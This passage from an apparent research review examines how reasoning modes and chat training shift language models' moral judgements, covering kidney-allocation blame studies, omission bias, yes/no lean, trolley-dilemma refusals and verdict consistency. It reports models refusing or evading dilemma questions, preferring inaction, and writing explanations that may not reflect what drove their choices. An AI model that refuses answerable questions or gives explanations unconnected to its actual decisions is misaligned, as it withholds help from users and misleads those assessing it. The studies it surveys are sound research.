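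The model answers three questions, on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 5 ("definitely yes"), about whether B is responsible for the behaviour, for the organ failure, and for not being selected for the transplant. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them with thinking both on and off, for a total of 19 configurations. Each configuration went through the eight versions of the story in ten separate sessions.

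| B is responsible for | People | Reasoning configurations | Non-reasoning configurations | Change when the same model thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 | +0.11 (p = 0.469) |
| the kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 | +0.36 (p = 0.047) |
| not being selected | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 | +0.56 (p = 0.016) |

The two middle columns compare different sets of models. The non-reasoning group includes Llama and Gemma models that have no counterpart in the reasoning group. It also includes GPT-OSS-120B, although Reblitz-Richardson found that its smaller version, GPT-OSS-20B, has reasoning on by default. The last column is better evidence about deliberation because it compares each of the seven models with itself.

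The statistical test used for that column considers only the direction and rank order of the seven changes. If thinking had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go up or down, and all seven would go the same way with probability $2/2^7$, or 0.016. The p-value for losing the transplant is 0.016, the smallest the test can produce with seven models, so thinking must have raised responsibility for that outcome in all seven. For the kidney failure, a p-value of 0.047 means that responsibility went up in six models and down slightly in one. This result would not be significant after a standard correction for asking three questions, which lowers the threshold to about 0.017.

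The size of the effect varied widely between models. Ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each rose by more than 0.7 points on average across the three questions, so the other five models must have averaged a rise of less than 0.2. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite hardly changed. Ratings of responsibility for the behaviour had little room to rise, because most models already put it near the top of the scale.

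### Why this is not a measure of outcome weight

Thinking had its largest effects on the questions about bad results. This does not support the prediction that reasoning raises outcome weight, because B has kidney failure and misses the transplant in every story. Measuring outcome weight would require another version in which B smokes just as much and knows the same risk but keeps healthy kidneys. Without that comparison, the study shows only that average ratings rose, which can happen without a change in the weight given to either beliefs or outcomes.

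The word "responsible" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that B caused something or that B deserves blame for it. The story says that A got the kidney because of B's behaviour, so in the causal sense B is responsible for not being selected. A model that reasons through the story may use this causal sense and give a higher rating, even if it assigns B no more blame.

One of the study's other experiments suggests that models do rely on this causal sense. In it, the patients need a hip replacement, and smoking makes recovery from surgery harder but did not cause their osteoarthritis. Models rated B's responsibility for the disease at only 1.75 on average, compared with 3.77 when smoking could have caused the kidney failure. But they held B almost equally responsible for not being selected for treatment, at 3.39 for the hip and 3.38 for the kidney.

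But causation can't explain all the ratings. Quitting after a diagnosis doesn't change what caused the disease, yet models rated B 0.46 points less responsible for the kidney failure when B had quit. Human ratings fell by 0.33 points. Models and people both seem to give B credit for quitting even when the question is about the past.

In a separate set of stories, models and people judged whether it was B's own *fault* that B did not get the kidney. On a scale from 1 to 7, models averaged 2.90 and people 4.84. Models with reasoning also assigned much less fault than people did, even though they had matched people on responsibility. The match on responsibility therefore does not show that reasoning makes models judge patients as people do in general.

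### What the patient knew and could have known

The stories about fault come closer to measuring the weight given to beliefs, because they vary what the patients knew when they chose whether to smoke, drink or use drugs. In one version, the patients knew the behaviour could damage their kidneys. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out, and most people around them knew. In a third, they did not know and could not easily have found out, and most people around them did not know either.

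The paper gives the models' average ratings for the versions in the top and bottom rows below, and for all three versions together. The middle row is calculated from those figures.

| What B knew | Responsible for the behaviour | Responsible for the kidney failure | At fault for missing the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the risk | 6.38 | 5.07 | 3.82 |
| Did not know, but could easily have found out | 5.89 | 4.52 | 3.43 |
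| Did not know and could not easily have found out | 3.87 | 2.08 | 1.45 |

B's belief changes between the top two rows, and the evidence available to B changes between the bottom two. An innocent belief lowers the models' ratings by about half a point or less when B could easily have learned the truth. Taking away that opportunity lowers them by about two more points. In Parfit's terms, the models' standard is closer to evidence-relative than to belief-relative wrongness. People hardly distinguished between the versions, and their average ratings varied by at most 0.61 points on any of these questions.

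Hosseini and colleagues also wrote versions in which a person or an AI agent wrongly told the patients that the behaviour was safe for their kidneys. Models rated B about as leniently as when B had no access to the facts, and the source of the advice made little difference. An evidence-relative judge would do the same, because misleading advice gives B a reason to believe something false.

If a coffee story doesn't say what evidence Grace had, written reasoning gives the model more opportunity to make assumptions about it. A test of how much weight the model gives to her belief should therefore state the evidence, and keep it the same when only her belief is supposed to change.

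Models saw every version of the knowledge stories in one long session, which may have made the differences in knowledge more obvious. The researchers checked this by asking each question in a separate conversation, and models still judged B much less responsible when B had no access to the facts.

With thinking turned on, most of the seven models again gave higher ratings of responsibility and fault, though the increase was less clear than in the first set of stories. The published comparison uses each model's average rating, but belief weight depends on the gap between ratings of different versions of a story. Researchers could use the existing data to check whether thinking changed that gap. For each model, they would subtract the gap between the top two rows with thinking off from the same gap with thinking on. Doing the same for the bottom two rows would show whether reasoning makes models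 more sensitive to the evidence.

### From responsibility to allocation

In the knowledge stories, the model also chooses whether to give the kidney to patient A, give it to patient B or decide at random. B has stopped the harmful behaviour, and the doctor expects both patients to do equally well, so there is no medical reason to prefer A. Among people, 67.6% chose A and 3.2% chose B. Language models chose to decide at random in 82.6% of cases. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.61 compared with 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 7.

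The researchers call this the *judgment-consequence gap*, because models hold B responsible but do not use that to decide who gets treatment. They conclude that reasoning widens it. The seven models decided at random in 88.0% of cases with thinking on and 81.5% with it off. Two models account for most of this change. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose A 32.8% of the time without thinking and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4 mini went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose A no more than 5% of the time in either mode, so thinking could not have lowered their rate by much.

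The preference for random allocation also depends partly on the format. When each question came in a separate conversation instead of one long session, the share of choices favouring random allocation fell from 83% to 64% across all configurations. Random allocation remained the most common choice, but the long session seems to have reinforced the preference.

These choices do not measure how much weight a judge gives to outcomes either, because B is already ill and the question is what the doctor should do next. A judge could think B entirely to blame for the kidney failure and still believe that doctors should not give treatment as a reward for good behaviour. In that respect the choice is more like deciding on a punishment than assigning blame, and people often treat those two questions differently.

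### Moral reasoning compared with other text

Turning on thinking gives a model both moral reasoning and more text to work with before it answers, and either could change the verdict. Reblitz-Richardson separated their effects in a further experiment with the models that sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. Before choosing an action, the model used up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. The model then had to answer, and he measured the probability it gave to the option that broke the moral norm in the story.

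Moral reasoning lowered that probability by 35 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 7.7 points in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, compared with restating the situation. The two drops are not comparable, because Llama finished its reasoning within the limit 90% of the time and OLMo only 8%, so OLMo usually answered after its reasoning had been cut off. To test whether this mattered, he cut off the restatements in the same way. Reasoning still lowered the probability by 32 points in Llama and 11.2 points in OLMo, so neither the amount of text nor the abrupt ending explains the effect.

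He also tested how much of OLMo's change came from just mentioning the norm. Starting the restatement with one sentence that named the norm lowered the probability by 2.5 points, about a third of the effect of reasoning. That share is a rough estimate, with an error range of 18% to 64%.

This control would need an addition for the coffee story. A restatement would include the fact that Grace thinks the powder is sugar, and that reminder alone could make the model use her belief more. Researchers could compare four conditions:

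- The model answers immediately.
- It first writes something unrelated, such as a description of a garden.
- It first restates Grace's story without judging her.
- It first reasons about how much she is to blame.

Comparing immediate answers with answers given after unrelated text would show the effect of extra tokens. Comparing answers after unrelated text with answers after a restatement of the story would show the effect of going over the facts, and any further change would come from moral reasoning. If the belief share was 0.50 after unrelated text, 0.65 after a restatement and 0.67 after moral reasoning, 0.15 of the 0.17 increase would come from a better grasp of the story.

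### When reasoning favours the rule over preventing harm

In most of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, following the norm is also the least harmful choice, so they cannot show whether reasoning favours following norms or reducing harm. He therefore had Claude and GPT write scenarios in which the two conflict, and kept 264 of them. In these, a rule requires written approval, but someone who is not present will suffer a loss if the model waits for it. The model can follow the rule, openly break it to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to help.

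Reasoning made models less likely to break the rule to prevent the loss. Compared with restating the situation, it lowered the probability by 7.6 points in OLMo and 5.0 in Llama. OLMo shifted towards following the rule, while Llama shifted towards contacting the approver. GPT-OSS-20B chose to prevent the loss in 54% of scenarios without reasoning, but in only 25% with its usual reasoning.

The agent in these scenarios knows about the loss in advance, so the experiment tests the effect of expected harm and does not measure outcome weight. But it casts doubt on the idea that more reasoning always means more attention to harm. A model that reasons about Grace might apply a rule, such as "never serve something you haven't identified", and blame her for breaking it. It would then also blame her in the benign case, where the powder is sugar, because she breaks the same rule. If the model reasoned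 from the death instead, it would blame her more mainly when someone dies. Comparing the accidental and benign cases could therefore distinguish these two sources of harsher verdicts.

### Reasoning from an irrelevant emotion

Reasoning can also use something that should be irrelevant to the verdict. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether inducing emotions in language models changes their decisions. They induced an emotion either by telling the model to feel it or by adding a pattern associated with it to the model's hidden states. In one task, the model read legal stories about civil wrongs and crimes and rated blame and punishment. With thinking on, Qwen3-4B gave harsher punishments when they had induced anger.

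People show a similar effect. In a 1998 experiment that Tak and colleagues cite, anger about something unrelated made people more punitive, but less so when they expected to be held accountable for their judgements. Having to justify a verdict may lead people to set aside feelings unrelated to the case. Writing out its reasoning did not have that effect on Qwen3.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. When the researchers used the prompt to tell the model what to feel, it usually kept a calm tone but used the emotion as a premise, as in "because I feel this, I choose that". When they changed the hidden states instead, the reasoning became emotional. In many of the study's tasks, inducing an emotion had little effect on decisions unless thinking was on. Reasoning made the models' choices between gambles more rational when no emotion was present, but it also left their decisions more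 open to emotions that were irrelevant to the task.

Reasoning may therefore amplify whatever the prompt makes prominent. In the coffee story, that could be Grace's innocent belief if the text dwells on the sugar tin, or the death if it describes the friend collapsing. Both predictions about reasoning could then be right, but for different versions of the story. Researchers could test this by keeping the facts fixed and changing only how much detail the story gives about the belief and the harm. The existing experiment cannot settle this because it varied the model's emotion, not what the person in the story believed or caused.

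### Do the written reasons produce the verdict?

A chain of thought can help explain a verdict only if the verdict depends on it. Hosseini and colleagues examined the written reasons from five model configurations with thinking turned on. In 279 cases, the model rated B highly responsible but still allocated the kidney at random. In 97% of these cases, the model acknowledged B's responsibility in writing and then appealed to fairness. The researchers take this to show that models deliberately decline to act on their judgement of responsibility.

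The percentage makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A program labelled the reasons mainly by searching for keywords, and almost any defence of a random choice will mention fairness or equal treatment. The researchers could not see the two GPT models' chains of thought, so they used explanations that those models wrote for the reader. Even a perfectly labelled chain of thought would show only which reasons the model wrote down, and the model might still have chosen at random without those reasons.

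*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons models wrote before a decision with those they wrote after one. The study used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two groups to save. Each group has one to five people, and the groups differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight of the types were *consequentialist* (about results, such as the number of lives saved) and eight were *deontological* (about duties and principles, such as treating everyone equally).

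The researchers scored the balance of reasons from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist). For decisions between groups of different sizes, they used a score from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger).

| Order | Balance of reasons | Saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Decision, then reasons | 0.23 | 0.64 |

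Models that decided before giving reasons wrote more about consequences than models that reasoned first, but saved the larger group less often. Their explanations are therefore a poor guide to how much their choices depended on the number of lives at stake. However, the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, so some of the explanations were for different choices. Comparing only the dilemmas in which a model made the same decision in either order would show whether the reasons still differed.

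An explanation that a model writes after its decision cannot have produced that decision. Reasons written beforehand can influence it, because the model computes every later token from the text so far, but the model may have made the same choice without them. Samway and colleagues found that reasons written beforehand were more strongly correlated with decisions than later explanations were. However, these are correlations across models, in which models that mention the number of lives more often also tend to save more people. They do not show that mentioning it changed any particular decision, and the researchers do not claim that it did.

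Training a model to reason seems to affect its decisions in these dilemmas as well. The researchers paired six reasoning models with the most similar ordinary models, which they told to think step by step. The reasoning model saved the larger group more often in every pair, and gave more consequentialist reasons in five. The decision score rose most for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.58 to 0.87 in a version trained to reason. Two pairs were Qwen 3 models with thinking mode on and off, so the weights within each pair were the same. Their scores rose by only 0.02 and 0.05, but were already above 0.9 with thinking off.

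Preference training with DPO had a similar effect on decisions, making all four tested models more likely to save the larger group. Both comparisons concern expected deaths, so a model could become more willing to save the larger group without judging an unlucky agent more harshly.

The most direct way to test whether written reasons produce a verdict is to change only those reasons. In a simple example, Reblitz-Richardson added a sentence naming the norm, which changed what OLMo did. For the coffee story, researchers could take a chain of thought that excuses Grace, change "her honest mistake excuses her" to "her honest mistake does not excuse her", and have the model complete its answer from the edited text. If its rating of blame stayed the same, that sentence probably had little influence on the verdict. Separately editing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the cup, would show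 how much any edit to the reasoning changes the ratings.

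## Whether alignment training makes models lenient or cautious

Developers use instruction tuning and preference training partly for *alignment*, which means making a model behave as its developers and users want. This training could make a model more lenient or more cautious, and a cautious answer can look kind or harsh depending on how researchers score it.

When Grace trusts the tin marked "sugar" and her friend dies, a model could respond to the accident in at least four ways.

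| Response | Example | Blame from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse Grace | "She had every reason to trust the tin, so she isn't to blame." | 0 |
| Blame her mildly | "She could have asked about the powder, so she bears a little of the blame." | 2 |
| Decline to judge | "This is a tragedy, and it isn't for me to assign blame." | none given |
| Advise against the risk | "Nobody should serve a powder without being sure what it is." | none given |

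Excusing Grace and blaming her mildly are different degrees of leniency. Declining to judge her and advising against the risk are forms of caution, and neither shows how much the model blames her. A model that tells people to check unfamiliar powders may still treat Grace as blameless, because the advice is about what to do next time. If researchers score a refusal to judge as sympathy or the advice as criticism, they will report a change in leniency when only caution has changed.

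### The bias towards inaction

*Omission bias* is a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions*, reproduced a classic demonstration with 313 people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger version in language models. In four studies, they asked models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would.

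Study 1 compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the study's 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and its nine scenarios that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

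Study 2, with 474 people, used reworded dilemmas and found the same preference for inaction. It also found that most of the models, unlike people, leaned towards answering "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model with this bias answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call to help and when asked whether to stay on it. Study 3, with 491 people, found both biases in everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts.

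404 Media also reports the size of the biases. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. If the models' choices had depended only on helping others, the two rates would have been the same. In the Reddit stories, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

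### Is chat training the source?

In Study 4, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, Meta's chat version and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases, while the base model and Centaur showed neither. They conclude that the biases probably come from tuning models for use as chatbots.

Including Centaur makes this a better test than comparing only base and tuned models. Random answers could hide a bias in the base model, just as they could hide the Knobe effect. Centaur was tuned on people's answers in experiments, so random answering is a less likely explanation for its lack of bias. Its result suggests that the content of the tuning data matters, not just whether a model is tuned. But the base model could also have had a hidden bias that Centaur lost by learning to imitate people.

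The comparison covers one model family and does not separate the stages of chat training. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to align the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour. But Meta's chat version was trained on both example answers and preferences, so either could be responsible.

Tuned models also differ widely in how much they favour inaction. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend will act only if the driver says so. In the second, the friend will act unless the driver objects. The model decides whether the driver should speak up. If it answers "no" in both versions, it recommends inaction each time, even though the friend puts the deer down only in the second.

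Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured inaction in both versions of the scenario in 49.1% of pairs, compared with 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, which was also in the 2025 study, did so in only 6.0% of pairs and favoured action both times in 8.7%. The amount of omission bias therefore varies between chat-trained models. The rates also depend on which scenarios researchers choose. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The average rate across eight models was 30% on these scenarios, compared with about 17% on a random sample from the full pool.

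In the deer test, "no" always means inaction, so a model that leans towards the word "no" gets the same score as one that prefers not to act. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" in half the cases would distinguish the two, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

Different forms of deliberation changed the results in different directions. When the models thought step by step, the average rate at which they chose inaction in both versions fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while the rate at which they chose action in both rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. The increase in the bias towards action was therefore about half as large as the reduction in omission bias. When the models gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it, the rate of inaction rose to 40.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered in favour of inaction may use its later reasoning to justify that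 answer. Their prompts forbade refusals, so the results exclude one of the most obvious forms of caution.

### How a preference for inaction can look like harshness

These studies concern what someone should do next, whereas Grace has already acted. A model that prefers inaction may judge that she should have left the coffee alone, which can look like harshness towards an honest mistake. How this preference affects belief weight and outcome weight depends on in which cases the model adds blame for acting.

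Grace acts in all four versions of the coffee story. If the invented model with ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 7 adds a point of blame for any act, its ratings become 2, 4, 6 and 8, and both weights stay the same. But omission bias concerns acts that cause harm, so the model might add a point only when the friend dies. The ratings would then be 1, 4, 5 and 8, outcome weight would rise from 2 to 3, and the belief share would fall from 0.67 to 0.57. Researchers might conclude that the model now gives more weight to outcomes in general, when it has only become harsher on harm caused by acting.

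A matching story about inaction could show the difference. Suppose Grace sees a small white tablet on the floor, takes it for a sweet and doesn't mention it. It was her friend's last dose of heart medicine, and the friend dies. Grace's belief is as innocent as in the coffee story, and the outcome is the same. If a model blames her for the coffee but not for the tablet, a preference for inaction could explain its verdict on the coffee. If it blames her for both, it judges honest mistakes harshly more generally.

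### How a lean towards "no" can look like leniency

A model that tends to answer "no" can look lenient or harsh, depending on the question. That answer excuses Grace if the question is "Was it wrong?" but condemns her if it is "Was it acceptable?"

This bias matters most when a model is undecided. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on twenty dilemmas. He found that changing the form of the question made little difference when a model had a firm view, but could change its answer when it was close to undecided. He described the pattern with the formula

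$$p=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}\right).$$

In the coffee story, $p$ would be the probability that the model condemns Grace, and $\theta$ its underlying view, from −1 (clearly acceptable) to 1 (clearly wrong). $m$ is the strength of the lean, and $s$ controls how gradually $p$ changes with $\theta$. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. A lean towards "no" subtracts $m$ for the question "Was it wrong?" and adds it for "Was it acceptable?" The table uses invented views, with $m$ and $s$ both set to 0.2.

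| Case | View, $\theta$ | Condemned when asked "Was it wrong?" | Condemned when asked "Was it acceptable?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign act | −0.8 | 1% | 5% |
| Accidental harm | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Attempted harm | 0.4 | 73% | 95% |
| Intentional harm | 0.8 | 95% | 99% |

Switching between "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?" changes the result for accidents by 46 percentage points, but for benign acts and intentional harm by only about four. If training gave a model this tendency to answer "no", the model could seem selectively lenient toward accidents in a study that used only the first question, and selectively harsh in one that used only the second. Asking both questions and averaging the results would remove most of the distortion.

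It is also unclear how common a lean towards "no" is. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five tuned models on questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they favour "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. But in his figures for opposite questions, four of the five models lean towards "yes". He asked the models whether they agreed with a claim and, separately, whether they disagreed with it, so a consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly half of the questions. By his counts, four models answered "yes" to 60–65% of them, and GPT-4o to 49%.

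The discrepancy comes from Braun's baseline. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" accepts the claim, but Braun compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model had *rejected* the claim when given two neutral options.

Huang's results vary by model. On a scale from −1 (always "no") to 1 (always "yes"), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with thinking off, while GPT-5.6-Luna scored −0.08 with no reasoning. Neither researcher tested base models, so the Llama comparison remains the main evidence that chat training creates the lean.

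### Refusals and wording

A recent replication of a trolley experiment shows that refusals can distort results too. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) reported that the reasoning model o1-mini gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with two ordinary models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, using 1,000 requests per model for each dilemma.

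The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, then asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. Himmelreich also tried three other wordings, sending each one to each model 100 times. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" in this wording test. The figures in brackets combine refusals and unclear answers where these exceeded 5%.

| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
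|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 14% (69%) | 100% | 100% | 86% (14%) |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% (72%) | 88% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| Dilemma described in full | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% (6%) |
| "Is it morally permissible?" | 99% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

With the original wording, GPT-4o refused 21% of requests and gave no clear answer to another 48%. Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o was willing to pull the lever in these cases too, and he attributes the refusals and unclear answers to the phrase "Should I". But the phrase alone can't have caused the refusals, because GPT-4o answered "yes" every time to a version that kept it and replaced only the opening sentence with a full description of the dilemma. Refusals and unclear answers also can't explain the whole rise to 100%, because GPT-4o had given a clear "no" to 17% of the original requests. Counting every refusal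 and unclear answer as a "yes" would bring the total to only 83%.

The reasoning models refused far more often in the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing someone to his death. In the main run, o3-mini refused 89% of 1,000 requests. In the wording test, it refused 86% of the time with the original prompt and 52% with the answer options reversed, but never when the prompt described the dilemma or asked whether pushing was permissible. o3 refused 55% of the time with the original prompt, 28% with the options reversed and 30% with the full description. GPT-4o hardly ever refused and answered "no" at least 97% of the time. Reasoning models can therefore be more or less evasive than an ordinary model, depending on the dilemma.

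The answer a model gives when it stops refusing can depend on how the prompt was changed. When Himmelreich reversed the answer options in the footbridge prompt, o3-mini refused less often and its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%. When he described the dilemma instead, the refusals disappeared and 71% of its answers were "yes". Researchers therefore can't tell from a refusal how the model would otherwise have answered that prompt.

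A model's advice can also differ from its moral verdicts. GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" to "Should I push?" no more than 7% of the time, but called pushing morally permissible 92% of the time. Similarly, a model might advise against using Grace's powder without condemning her for using it. GPT-4o-mini is a weak example, though, because it answered "yes" to the trolley question even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

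Leaving out refusals could make a model look more lenient about Grace than it is. Suppose that before training it excuses her in 50 of 100 answers and blames her in the other 50. After training, it declines to answer in 40 of the cases where it would have blamed her. Of the 60 remaining verdicts, 50 excuse her, so measured leniency rises from 50% to 83% although the model's underlying judgement hasn't changed. Leniency would be 50% if every refusal were counted as blame and 90% if every refusal were counted as an excuse, so the 60 verdicts alone don't show whether the model became more lenient.

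*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* handled refusals by sending a standard follow-up that asked the model to choose one of the options. This produces a verdict for every case, but some verdicts come from a more insistent prompt. Reporting the initial refusals separately would show whether the follow-up affected the results.

Refusals may matter less when researchers give current models a full story and let them answer freely. Huang had models state a decision in their own words, and 97.5% of 23,035 responses chose one side. But he left two dilemmas about veterinary care out of his main analysis because some models refused to answer them.

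A model's answers can also change from one test date to another. GPT-4o's rate of "yes" answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30% on 5 March to 14% on 14 March, although Himmelreich used the same version of the model. A company may have changed the software around a model without changing its weights, so a change in answers between dates may not be an effect of training.

### Kinder to honest mistakes, or harsher?

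The evidence that chat training can make models more cautious is stronger than the evidence that it changes how they assign blame. Besides the Llama comparison, Bhatia and colleagues found that tuning on real chatbot conversations made a model more neutral about immigration. But preference training doesn't always encourage caution. Reblitz-Richardson found that it made OLMo 3 slightly more likely (by 1.1 percentage points) to choose an advantageous option that broke a moral norm, even when nothing was at stake.

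The claim that training makes models harsher has only indirect support. In Raimondi and colleagues' side-effect stories, tuning raised ratings of intention, which could lead to more blame, but the agents knew what their actions would cause. *CORDA* (2026) offers another possible reason to expect harshness. Models told to follow a utilitarian rule and sacrifice one person to save five did so less often as the killing became more direct, from pulling a lever to taking a person's organs. The paper attributes this to training on human feedback, which it says teaches models to avoid text that resembles harm.

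If that explanation is right, a vivid description of the poisoning might make a tuned model more reluctant to excuse Grace. But the experiment did not compare models before and after this training. People also object more to direct killing, so the models could have learned the distinction from human writing during pretraining.

The anger experiment by Tak and colleagues measured blame itself but did not compare training stages. Anger tended to increase blame when thinking was on. When thinking was off, the effect was weaker or absent in some models and reversed in others. These results don't show that written reasoning makes models harsher without anger.

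Showing that training makes models kinder to honest mistakes requires evidence that it makes them more lenient toward those mistakes in particular. The experiments on inaction, answering "no" and refusals don't vary whether an agent has a false belief about the harm, so they can't provide that evidence. Models were also reluctant to allocate kidneys by fault, but they still held the patients responsible, so this reluctance isn't evidence of selective leniency either.

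Two studies from earlier sections bear more directly on selective leniency, but their results differ. Hosseini and colleagues found that models held patients much less responsible when the patients could not have known the risk, a distinction that people hardly made. In *SimpleToM*, GPT-4o mini usually called it unreasonable for Mary to buy crisps whose mould she could not have seen. Neither study tested a base model, so either tendency could have been present before alignment training.

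## Whether training and reasoning make verdicts more consistent

Leniency towards honest mistakes is hard to measure if a model also changes its verdict for unrelated reasons. Researchers use "consistency" to mean at least four things.

| Consistency | What changes | Example with the coffee story |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeated samples | only the chance element in the model's choice of words | asking the same question 20 times |
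| Across rewordings | the text, but not its moral content | calling Grace "Helen", or serving tea |
| Across answer formats | how the model has to answer | asking for reasons before the verdict instead of after it |
| Between models | the model | asking both Claude and GPT |

A model can do well on one kind of consistency and badly on another. With the temperature at zero, it may answer a question the same way every time but change its answer if the story has Grace's friend drink tea. Two models can also agree on a verdict that both would change if the question had a different format.

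Consistency can also mean that verdicts fit together logically. If a model judges one violation worse than a second, and the second worse than a third, it should judge the first worse than the third. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this property, called *transitivity*, using choices between military targets, and found that some models' choices were not transitive.

### When a steady answer is a mistake

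Low variation in a model's verdicts is good only if the model also changes its verdict when something relevant changes. A model that rates blame at 4 in all four versions of the coffee story, in every wording, is perfectly consistent, but its belief weight and outcome weight are both zero.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with 30 one-sentence scenarios from earlier psychology studies. They reworded each one, changing a few words or even a single letter to alter its meaning. They randomly assigned 374 people to rate either the original or the reworded set, from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models.

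| Change of wording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| campaigning to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| setting traps for "stray cats" → "rats" | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the average rating moved by 2.20 points for people, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the "shave" version had a standard deviation of only 0.17, so it would have scored well on a test of repeatability even though its answer was wrong. On the original items, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher.

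Moral insight explains only part of people's 2.20 points, because some of the new sentences are absurd. One describes a man who stops his wife from "leaving earth or interacting with aliens". People rated it −0.06 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.47, which suggests that they disagreed or were unsure how to judge it. The models may also have read "shave" as a misprint, although the instructions warned that odd wording was not an error.

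The other two models were Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of it tuned on people's answers in psychology experiments. Their ratings moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points respectively when the meaning changed, so the tuning made almost no difference to the size of the shift.

The same failure could occur with the coffee story, because "Grace thinks it is sugar" and "Grace thinks it is poison" differ by one word. A model that responds to a story's overall resemblance to a familiar one would rate both versions nearly the same, so its belief weight would be close to zero however often researchers repeated the question.

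These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. A later experiment with a different design found that verdicts changed more. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 instruction-tuned models dilemmas in which someone can break a moral rule to prevent harm. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative. Nearly all the models became more likely to favour breaking the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Turning on reasoning made little difference.

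The changes to the scenarios affected models and people somewhat differently, though. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, turning the stranger into a relative had the largest effect, at 12.2 points, and spelling out the benefit had the smallest, at 8.3. For most models, spelling out the benefit had the largest effect. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether its verdicts would change in the same cases as theirs.

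GPT-4o-mini was among the models tested, and its changes correlated at least moderately with people's (0.28 to 0.50). So its trouble in the earlier study may be with tiny edits to familiar sentences rather than with moral context in general. But responding to context is not always an improvement. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that models made fewer helpful choices after emotionally negative material that was irrelevant to the decision.

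### Steadier answers after training

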